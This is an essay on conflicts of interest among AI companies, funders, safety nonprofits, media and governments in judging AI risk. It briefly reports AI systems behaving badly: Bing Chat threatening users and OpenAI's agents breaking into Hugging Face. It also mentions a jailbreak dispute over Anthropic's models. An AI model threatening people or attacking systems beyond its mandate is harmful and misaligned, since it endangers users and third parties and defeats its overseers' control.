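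Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, ask readers to guess who made three statements. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress not to act on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, Fred Singer called the science of global warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action". The third statement came from members of Congress who opposed an AI bill in 2024. The statements are hard to tell apart, but their similar wording does not show that all the speakers acted in bad faith. A call for more evidence is dishonest if the speaker already has it, as the tobacco companies did, but reasonable if the evidence is missing.

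### Where the comparison fits AI, and where it fails

AI companies, like tobacco companies, hold much of the evidence about their products and employ or fund many of the people who study them. They can also keep quiet about failures. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on their causes. Hiscott cites Meta, which may have submitted a specially tuned version of a model to a public ranking and then released a different one.

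The comparison with tobacco is weaker on the evidence. By 1954 doctors had data on lung cancer deaths among smokers. No AI catastrophe has happened, so someone who doubts that AI will cause one may be wrong but is not denying data of that kind. Nor has anyone published internal documents showing that an AI company privately thought catastrophe much more likely than it told the public. Their absence is only mildly reassuring, because most of the damning tobacco documents stayed secret until lawsuits and leaks in the 1990s.

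The most obvious difference from cigarette makers is that some AI companies warn the public themselves. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement comparing their product to a pandemic, and no cigarette maker of the 1950s signed a comparable one. OpenAI also disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hiscott accepts that such warnings limit the analogy.

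However, a company can warn about AI in general while playing down the danger of the model it is selling. A general warning creates little legal risk and is not about any particular product, whereas a finding that next month's model is unsafe could delay its release. The tobacco comparison is therefore more useful for assessing a company's statements about its own models than its warnings about AI in general.

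### What technology executives have said

The heads of the largest technology companies have mostly dismissed the risk of extinction or said nothing about it. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook (now Meta) was asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and replied "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. In June 2023 Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general, human-level abilities. That November The New Yorker quoted Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, comparing AI to a microwave oven. By late 2024 Elon Musk was the only head of a technology giant to have said explicitly that AI could end humanity, though Sundar Pichai of Google had said in 2023 that people might lose control of it.

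These statements count against the idea that alarm is a reliable way to sell AI. Huang had as much to gain from enthusiasm for AI as anyone, and he chose to reassure people. There is also some evidence that Zuckerberg had regulators in mind. In *Genius Makers*, the journalist Cade Metz writes that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm by moving into AI. Zuckerberg may also have sincerely thought Musk was wrong.

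Sam Altman's statements about AI danger changed as OpenAI grew. In February 2015, before he co-founded the company, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In November 2023 he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his essay *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024) mentioned no downside more specific than disruption to jobs. The change fits his commercial interest, but he had also seen eight more years of AI research by then. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call to slow down, so his public alarm has not simply faded as the company's value has risen.

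### Opposition to regulation and calls for more evidence

A company's response to a proposed binding rule is usually more informative than its chief executive's statements in interviews. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophic harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove most of the provisions that allowed enforcement before any harm occurred. After they amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

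OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024 fits poorly with the theory that its warnings were a bid for regulation, because the bill would have spared small developers and Altman had asked Congress for licensing the year before. OpenAI said it wanted federal rules instead of state ones. That position was reasonable, but it was also convenient for OpenAI because Congress was not close to passing any.

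The companies were less hostile to later, milder laws. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted similar federal or European commitments. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a comparable law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support. Meta was more consistently opposed. In July 2025 it refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed.

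Opponents of SB 1047 often said the evidence of danger was too thin. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before adopting policies that are hard to undo.

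Casper and colleagues reply that this standard can prevent governments from ever getting the evidence. If companies hold the data and no law makes them disclose it, the evidence will stay thin, and that will remain an argument against passing such a law. They therefore want governments to start with rules that produce information. They also found that five of the seventeen researchers had not disclosed ties to for-profit companies. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and the others had co-founded start-ups. In October 2024 a note was added to the article saying that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not which ones.

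The researchers should have disclosed those ties, but twelve of the seventeen had no such undisclosed affiliation, and the group also called for incident reporting and a registry. People who only wanted delay would probably not have asked for either. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp. A fair test of such a request is whether the person making it supports rules that would produce the evidence. Someone who opposes safety rules for lack of data and also opposes disclosure looks much more like the tobacco companies.

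Some of the evidence that was missing in 2024 has since appeared. Anthropic has judged that one of its models could meaningfully help a person with basic training make a known weapon, and OpenAI's agents have attacked another company. Neither shows that the doubters were wrong about the models of 2024, but a politician would find Lofgren's sentence harder to defend today.

### Money in the 2026 elections

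Parts of the industry also spent heavily to influence which legislators were elected. They mostly used super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The best known is Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, lists its main donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million. The group supports light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws.

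Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also takes money from the industry. According to Gage, Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go towards elections. Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. Meta put $65 million into its own super PACs but took back $25 million in the summer of 2026. The company said only that it had made "adjustments", according to Anastasakos (2026) in *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*.

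The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act, but six months later its president's money was helping to defeat Bores. Bores lost the June primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety and has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

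Leading the Future fared badly after that. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million when OpenAI's staff objected. In November the network lost all three competitive races it had entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina on which it had spent $4.8 million. Public First's Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost. The winners included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047. Gage counts $27.9 million spent by the industry's super PACs in federal races and $44.4 million by groups that want stricter rules. Stan, using a different tracker, gives a higher total of $79 million.

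These results are weak evidence of what voters think about AI risk. Democrats won almost everywhere, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes. The advertisements often had nothing to do with AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that a group in the Leading the Future network promoted a Democrat in Utah as having "fought back against MAGA", while another AI-funded advertisement promoted a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

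The spending is good evidence that some of the richest people in AI will pay to avoid strict regulation. It is much weaker evidence that they play down the danger, because a donor who thought the risk was real might still believe that state laws were a bad way to deal with it. Campaign Legal Center argues that AI money on all sides, which it puts at more than $180 million in donations, drowns out ordinary voters, and compares it to the political spending of oil and drug companies. Even so, voters in this election went against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

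### What employees may say

A company can also influence the public's view of AI risk by controlling what its employees say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign. He said the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

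Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, and that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and had his signature on them. OpenAI dropped the provision that month and released former employees from their promises. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to earned shares. It stopped using them as standard in July 2024 and told former employees they were free to speak. While such agreements were in force, a former employee's silence was poor evidence that she had seen nothing to worry about.

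In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). Early reports said they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI has insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

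Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a different account. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and he answered that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say they followed the working norms of the time and deny being the source of a leak to the press. They fear that former colleagues can no longer tell what they are allowed to share.

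Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a written rule that their colleagues also broke routinely, but OpenAI would then need to explain why it enforced the rule against these three. An outsider would need to know what they shared, what the policy said at the time, and how OpenAI had treated others who did the same. OpenAI has not published any of this. Even if the company had good grounds, employees who see safety researchers dismissed after working with an outside investigator may become more reluctant to report bad news. On the other hand, OpenAI disclosed the attack itself and invited METR to investigate, which a company trying to hide the incident would be unlikely to do. METR published a detailed report in August.

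### Sceptics who do not profit from reassurance

Many people who doubt that AI threatens humanity have no stake in an AI company, and others held their view before they had one. Some people also oppose particular bills for reasons unrelated to the size of the risk, as Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science", as Casper and colleagues point out, but he also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Someone who thought the risk was very high could make the same objection.

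Yann LeCun's case is harder to judge. He won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and he has long argued that intelligent machines will not want to dominate people, because that desire comes from human evolution and not from intelligence. He joined Facebook in December 2013 to run its AI research, and Metz reports that Zuckerberg brought him to the 2014 meeting with Musk for support. Few people debated extinction from AI before then, so there is little record of what LeCun thought about it before he worked for a company with an interest in the answer.

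LeCun has, however, publicly contradicted Meta on a closely related question, calling large language models a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence while the company was spending billions of dollars on them. This shows that he was willing to say things Meta would rather not hear, though Meta had no reason to object when he dismissed the risk of extinction. At the end of 2025 he left to start his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is trying to build AI that learns how the physical world works. He now profits if investors believe that language models will stall, and also if they believe that his alternative will be controllable. His assurances on both points therefore deserve less weight than those of an equally expert person with no financial stake. But anyone can examine his argument about the wish to dominate without knowing who pays him. The mathematical breakthroughs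 that language models made in 2026 are evidence against his claim that they are a dead end, whatever his reasons for making it.

The theory that people play down AI risk out of self-interest fits the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor much less well. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), they write that estimating the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI "is not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate a prediction. They argue against restrictive policies based on such estimates, a position that suits AI companies. But much of the book attacks the industry's products, such as software marketed as able to predict which job applicants will perform well, and a company paying for friendly scholarship would not want that. Kapoor once worked at Facebook, and both men gain readers from being known as sceptics. Those interests are small compared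 with a founder's shares, and the two could attract those readers by challenging companies' boasts as much as by doubting their warnings.

Honest sceptics can still be useful to companies that want to avoid regulation. A lobbyist can quote Narayanan and Kapoor on the weakness of extinction forecasts and leave out their chapters on faulty products, just as drug companies could fund scientists whose honest views already suited them. Legislators who hear only the selected passages will get a biased picture, even though nobody has lied to them or paid Narayanan and Kapoor.

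If nobody can estimate the probability of catastrophe, nobody can say that it is low, so the argument supports less reassurance than companies might like. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the future is uncertain, and favour making society more resilient over restricting AI based on a guess. Casper and colleagues think the same uncertainty justifies making companies investigate and disclose. These positions conflict less than the public debate suggests, since a company could report incidents and open its records without any government first deciding how likely extinction is.

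## The interests of safety organisations, their funders and public commentators

Nonprofits that warn about AI do not sell models, but they too depend on what people believe about its dangers. An organisation that exists to prevent an AI catastrophe needs donors to think one is possible. If its researchers decided the danger was small, the honest course would be to close or find another cause, and the researchers would lose their salaries and their influence over policy.

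Donors who want their money to achieve something are unlikely to spend it on a disaster that nobody can prevent. Coefficient Giving, the field's best-known grantmaker, looks for problems that are "large, tractable, and neglected relative to their size", according to the encyclopedia article *Coefficient Giving*. Applicants therefore have reason to describe the risk as serious but also as something that a few more researchers could reduce, which is not necessarily the most frightening claim available. Evaluators have a further reason for restraint, since they need AI companies to keep giving them access.

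### Who pays for AI safety work

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, had directed more than $4 billion in grants by June of that year. Only part of this went to AI, and the rest to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff of its own, and the couple work closely with Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz is the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, according to a New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

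Some of this money has gone to people who test models. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave $265,000 to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit where METR began. Two years later METR announced about $17 million from the Audacious Project, which pools gifts from many donors. In September 2026 the commentator Kevin Bass (2026) claimed on X that METR depends on Moskovitz's money and is therefore "on Anthropic's payroll". The documented link is much weaker than he claimed. A grant from a foundation that owns shares in a company is not a salary from that company, though it might still make an evaluator reluctant to damage the donor's investment.

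Other grants have paid for advice to politicians. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows who know about AI or biotechnology in congressional offices and federal agencies. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy's money was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Congress employs few technical experts, so a fellow who thinks extinction is plausible could influence a bill without any instruction from the donor. A fellow who dismisses the risk could have the same influence, but a donor who worries about extinction is less likely to fund one.

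Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pays for reporters to work at established news outlets. The Tarbell Center publishes Transformer, a news site that discloses in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that Coefficient Giving is its primary funder. Rules that keep donors away from individual stories can prevent interference, but they do not affect which subjects get a reporter. A newspaper with a subsidised AI reporter will probably run more stories about AI. However, Transformer's analysis of the midterms played down AI's effect on the results, although a campaigner would prefer politicians to hear that the effect was large.

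### The funder's stake in Anthropic

Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and later attended its board meetings as a non-voting observer. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not personally profit from selling them. Their spokesman declined to tell the New York Times which nonprofit it was.

Bass says the Good Ventures Foundation received the Anthropic shares. He also says the stake was worth $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. These figures are consistent with each other. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and a $500 million stake at that price would be worth about $8 billion if the company were valued at $1 trillion and new share issues had not diluted the stake. This calculation doesn't show who owns the shares, and neither do the latest tax figures in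 ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which cover the year to June 2024, before the transfer. A foundation has to list its investments in its annual return, so the following year's return should show the shares if Bass is right.

Judging by the tax figures, Good Ventures could survive the loss of any Anthropic shares it holds, although he also claims that many of METR's funders would "go under" if Anthropic did. Good Ventures had $7.9 billion in assets in June 2024 and spent $377 million that year. At that rate it could have continued for about 21 years without any Anthropic shares. If it has since added $7.7 billion of them and its other assets have not changed, Anthropic would make up about half of its wealth, which is a large interest.

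The people involved also have close personal ties. When Open Philanthropy announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Amodei also lived in the same house as Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In 2021 the Amodeis and five colleagues founded Anthropic. In 2024 Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, left Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported that he was working on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The 2017 disclosure was unusually frank and let readers discount Open Philanthropy's judgment of OpenAI, but it did not make that judgment independent.

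The amounts at stake are about to become much larger. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026) reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price. Within days the company's value had slipped towards $1 trillion, which would make the pledge worth about $75 billion, still roughly fifteen times what Good Ventures has given away so far. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic also commits 5% of its shares, subject to stockholders' approval, to a fund that might make large donations to nonprofits, though not for lobbying or political giving.

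Anthropic's founders and employees may give much of their money to global health or animal welfare instead of AI. Still, even a safety organisation that has never received money from Anthropic's shareholders now has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Coefficient Giving is likely to be one of the two main channels for this new money, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, which calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives. Its chief executive told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want" companies regulating themselves. Grantmakers may sincerely hold that view and still find it awkward to fund a harsh critic of the company whose staff supply their money.

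### What the stake should predict

Critics can treat the same shares as a motive to exaggerate danger or to play it down. If Anthropic grows, its shareholders' foundations can pay for more warnings. But a very alarming finding about Anthropic's models could reduce the value of the shares, and a pause in AI development almost certainly would. Bass makes both accusations, saying that the funded organisations promote "AI Doom" and that METR cannot risk disrupting Anthropic's growth. Unless he says which effect is stronger, he could take any METR report, harsh or mild, as confirming one accusation or the other.

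Each accusation still implies predictions. If the stake leads organisations to exaggerate the danger, their warnings should have become more alarming as its value rose, and should be more alarming than those of similar organisations with other donors. If it leads them to play the danger down, they should criticise Anthropic less harshly than OpenAI, oppose a pause, and avoid criticising Anthropic when it is selling shares. The stake could also lead them to do both, by describing AI in general as terrifying and Anthropic as the responsible exception, which would suit a shareholder best.

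Recent events mostly contradict the second and third predictions. On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". CAIS accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while pitching it to investors as an advantage, and of dropping its promise to pause unilaterally (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz himself told the New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety benchmarks, said Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

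These people could hardly have chosen a worse moment for Anthropic's shareholders, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Open Philanthropy's grants to CAIS date mainly from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about organisations that need its money now. Some signatories had interests of their own. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded Anthropic's rival xAI. Moskovitz risked little by making his appeal, because nobody expected Anthropic to stop on his advice. Selling the shares, or using the proceeds to campaign for a pause, would have been a more convincing sign that he puts safety above the investment.

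The charge of exaggeration is harder to test. Alarm and Anthropic's value have both risen since early 2025, but so have the abilities of AI models. Bass says that more money makes the alarm louder "independent of objective facts". This may be true of the volume of warnings, since a richer movement can pay for more reports and reporters. A reader who hears the same warning from five organisations with one funder should not count it as five independent opinions. But whether the warning is exaggerated depends on its content, because a poorly funded organisation could have made the same claim.

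### Dan Hendrycks and SB 1047

The most specific charge of profiting from alarm has been against Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS. CAIS's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed. Pirate Wires (2024) reported on 19 July that Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, a company that had launched publicly three days earlier with tools for AI safety compliance. The bill would have required large developers to hire auditors, and Gray Swan's tools looked suitable for producing the data those auditors would want, so Hendrycks stood to make money from a law he was promoting.

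On 25 July Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict" and stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company said that it had no position on SB 1047, would not design its products to meet the bill's auditing requirements, and would never become a compliance auditor.

Hendrycks removed the financial conflict when he gave up his shares in Gray Swan, but he had promoted the bill while he owned them, and he acted only after a journalist had written about the conflict. The bill's supporters and legislators should have been told earlier. He also continued to advise the company, so he presumably still wanted it to do well. But he kept campaigning for SB 1047 after he could no longer profit from Gray Swan's sales. Someone who backed the bill mainly for the money would more likely have kept the shares and left the campaigning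 to others.

Divesting was partly a sacrifice, but it also weakened a useful argument for the bill's opponents. It is therefore better evidence that Hendrycks put the bill ahead of this investment than that he was right about the risk. Gray Swan has since tested models for large AI companies even though the bill never became law, which supports the company's claim that its business did not depend on the bill.

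Hendrycks was also the safety adviser to Musk's company xAI, as Quach (2024) reported in *AI safety bill driven by fears Trump would reverse efforts*, though this tie got less attention. He reportedly took a salary of one dollar and no shares. That addresses his personal financial interest, but an adviser may want his company to succeed without owning any of it, and a company that is behind its rivals may gain from a rule that slows the leaders. xAI would have had to follow the same rule, so the advantage is far from certain.

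Hendrycks's critics had interests too. Andreessen's firm opposed the bill, and Andrew Ng runs a fund that invests in AI start-ups. In his Halloween letter of 2024, Ng cited Hendrycks's "concerning conflict of interest" as an example of the incentives for alarm, without mentioning that Hendrycks had divested three months earlier. In the same letter, published in The Batch, Ng encourages people to state their own motives, and he says openly that he is "strongly pro open source". Stating this preference is useful, but less informative than disclosing an investment would be.

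### What attracts an audience

Commentators need attention whether they are alarmed or not. Ng describes fear as an easy way to get talked about, and adds that legislators can use it to present themselves as saviours. Authors also have books to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead a nonprofit that studies AI risk, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the same year the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. A book with a title that described the risk as moderate but uncertain would probably sell fewer copies than either.

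The best evidence on how wording affects readers comes from *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023). The researchers analysed 12,448 of the experiments that the website Upworthy ran between January 2013 and April 2015, in which it showed visitors different headlines for the same story, chosen at random. These experiments included 53,699 headlines and about 2.8 million clicks. The researchers used a standard word list to count positive words, such as "love", and negative ones, such as "awful".

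In relative terms, each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. On average, 1.39% of the people who saw a headline clicked on it, so one more negative word would add about 320 clicks to the roughly 13,900 expected from a million views. The difference is small for one article, but an editor who chose the headline with more clicks every day would learn to prefer negative ones. The effect of negative words was strongest for stories about government and the economy, which are probably the closest of the study's topics to AI policy.

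The researchers had predicted that words associated with fear would attract more clicks, but a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of these words in a headline lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%. Words associated with sadness raised the odds by the same amount, and the result for anger was inconclusive. Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people decide what to share, because sharing is public, unlike reading. A headline about human extinction might therefore be shared widely even if other headlines get more clicks.

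None of the experiments was about AI coverage, and Upworthy was a site for uplifting stories in an unusual style. Because each experiment compared headlines for a single story, the study also cannot show whether readers prefer stories about catastrophe to stories about, for example, better medical scans. A negative headline also doesn't have to exaggerate the danger. "AI companies are lying to you about extinction" is as negative as "AI could kill us all", and an editor looking for clicks has similar reasons to publish either. The study supports the idea that news about AI will be gloomier than the facts, but not that it will overstate existential risk in particular.

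In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that reporters repeated Hubinger's 10% figure and similarly alarming round numbers and seldom asked for evidence. The complaint is fair, but Jones was writing for Pull The Plug, a group that campaigns against the AI industry and asks readers for donations at the top of the same page. He also writes that the industry's past warnings, including those about loss of control, have not come true, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face three months before his article appeared in October 2026.

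Both camps also pay for publicity. In November 2025 Build American AI, a nonprofit connected to the super PAC Leading the Future, announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single national AI law. The Future of Life Institute, which wants much stricter limits on AI, runs a programme that funds online creators to make videos about AI risk. A viewer who doesn't know about the payment may take such a video for the creator's independent opinion, which is a problem whether the video is alarming or reassuring.

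### Money forgone and beliefs that came first

People who work on AI safety often reply that anyone who wanted money would have joined an AI company. Many Anthropic employees are about to become millionaires, and a skilled engineer who works for a nonprofit has probably given up the chance to be one of them. Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth to speak freely about OpenAI. Sacrifices like these are good evidence that the person is sincere.

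The reply is weaker for people who could not have got those jobs. A safety organisation may offer a policy analyst or a campaigner the best pay and the most influence available to them. People who leave a company over safety can also lose little money if a rival is hiring. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI over safety in 2024, he joined Anthropic within weeks and probably received shares that have since risen enormously in value. Someone who did give up a fortune because she thought AI was dangerous may also find it harder to admit later that she was mistaken.

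Safety organisations can also reply that belief led to the funding, not the other way round. Open Philanthropy made the risks of advanced AI a priority in 2016, five years before Anthropic existed, so the shares cannot explain why it started. In 2023 it held an essay contest to challenge its own views about AI. It gave the two first prizes, of $50,000 each, to essays that offered reasons for less alarm, which it would not have done if it only wanted its fears confirmed. One essay argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years, and the other argued that human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly grow beyond its makers' control.

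Donors who are sincerely concerned about AI risk can still give the people they fund a financial interest in sharing that concern. They look for researchers who share it, and those researchers' careers then depend on it. A one-off prize for criticism would not support a sceptic who wanted to spend ten years looking for reasons why AI might be safe. She would need a salary, and could probably find one at an AI company, where she would have the opposite conflict of interest.

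## The interests of governments

Governments also have conflicts of interest in assessing how dangerous AI is, even though they do not sell AI models or depend on donations. Officials gain or lose depending on what the public believes about the danger, and they work for politicians who want other things besides an accurate assessment.

Most of what politicians want from AI gives them a reason to play the danger down. AI investment raises tax revenue and share prices, and ministers take credit for both. Armed forces want the best models, and no government likes to slow its own companies while a rival country's catch up. In a July 2025 order on AI exports, excerpted in George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), President Trump listed "continued technological dominance" as one aim. Elections add to this incentive, because a data centre brings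 construction jobs before the next vote, while a disaster may come years later or never. But a government has to cope with all the damage inside its borders, which gives it a reason for caution that a company's shareholders lack. It has much less reason to count damage abroad.

Other officials gain from alarm, since security agencies and regulators win money and legal powers by pointing to threats. They are also blamed more for missing a threat than for raising a false alarm. An intelligence chief who fails to warn of an attack may lose her job, while one who warns of an attack that never comes can say the warning helped prevent it.

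### The missile gap

American estimates of Soviet missiles around 1960 are a well-documented case of threat inflation. Many officials feared that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles much faster than the United States, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. The intelligence agencies had little hard evidence, and the armed services disagreed about what it meant. In a joint estimate of June 1961, Air Force intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had about 120 working launchers, while the Army and Navy thought there were only a few. The Air Force ran America's land-based missiles and wanted more of them, and the Army and Navy competed with it for money. By September, satellite photographs had led the CIA to cut its own estimate from 50–100 launchers to 10–25, and the true number was probably four.

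The Air Force's figure was about thirty times too high, an error that favored its budget. Its officers may have made an honest mistake, because the evidence was thin. The Army and Navy had an interest in a low number, and they were nearly right. Knowing only what each service stood to gain would not have been enough to tell which of them to believe. The correction did not stop the build-up, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

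### The United States in 2026

Trump began his second term by revoking Joe Biden's order on AI oversight, and in December 2025 he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. His administration's policy began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Officials drafted an order that would have given the government 90 days to review such models, but Trump put it aside in May because he worried that it would stifle innovation. The Brennan Center, a legal institute critical of the administration, writes in *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that David Sacks reportedly helped persuade Trump to wait, and dropped his opposition once officials had cut the review period to 30 days.

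Trump signed the shorter version on 2 June. In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledged "new national security considerations". Developers may volunteer a model for government testing up to 30 days before they give it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the scheme covers, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

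Ten days later the Commerce Department forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic could not easily tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the letter gave no details and that officials had described only a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. It also said that it had reviewed a demonstration and that other public models could find the same minor flaws without any jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but officials have not published evidence that would settle the matter.

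The department allowed a limited release of Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the models would reach people who should not have them (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Officials had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*), and OpenAI complied.

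In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework for government access to models before release, and declined to publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, calls the arrangement "voluntary" in name only. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

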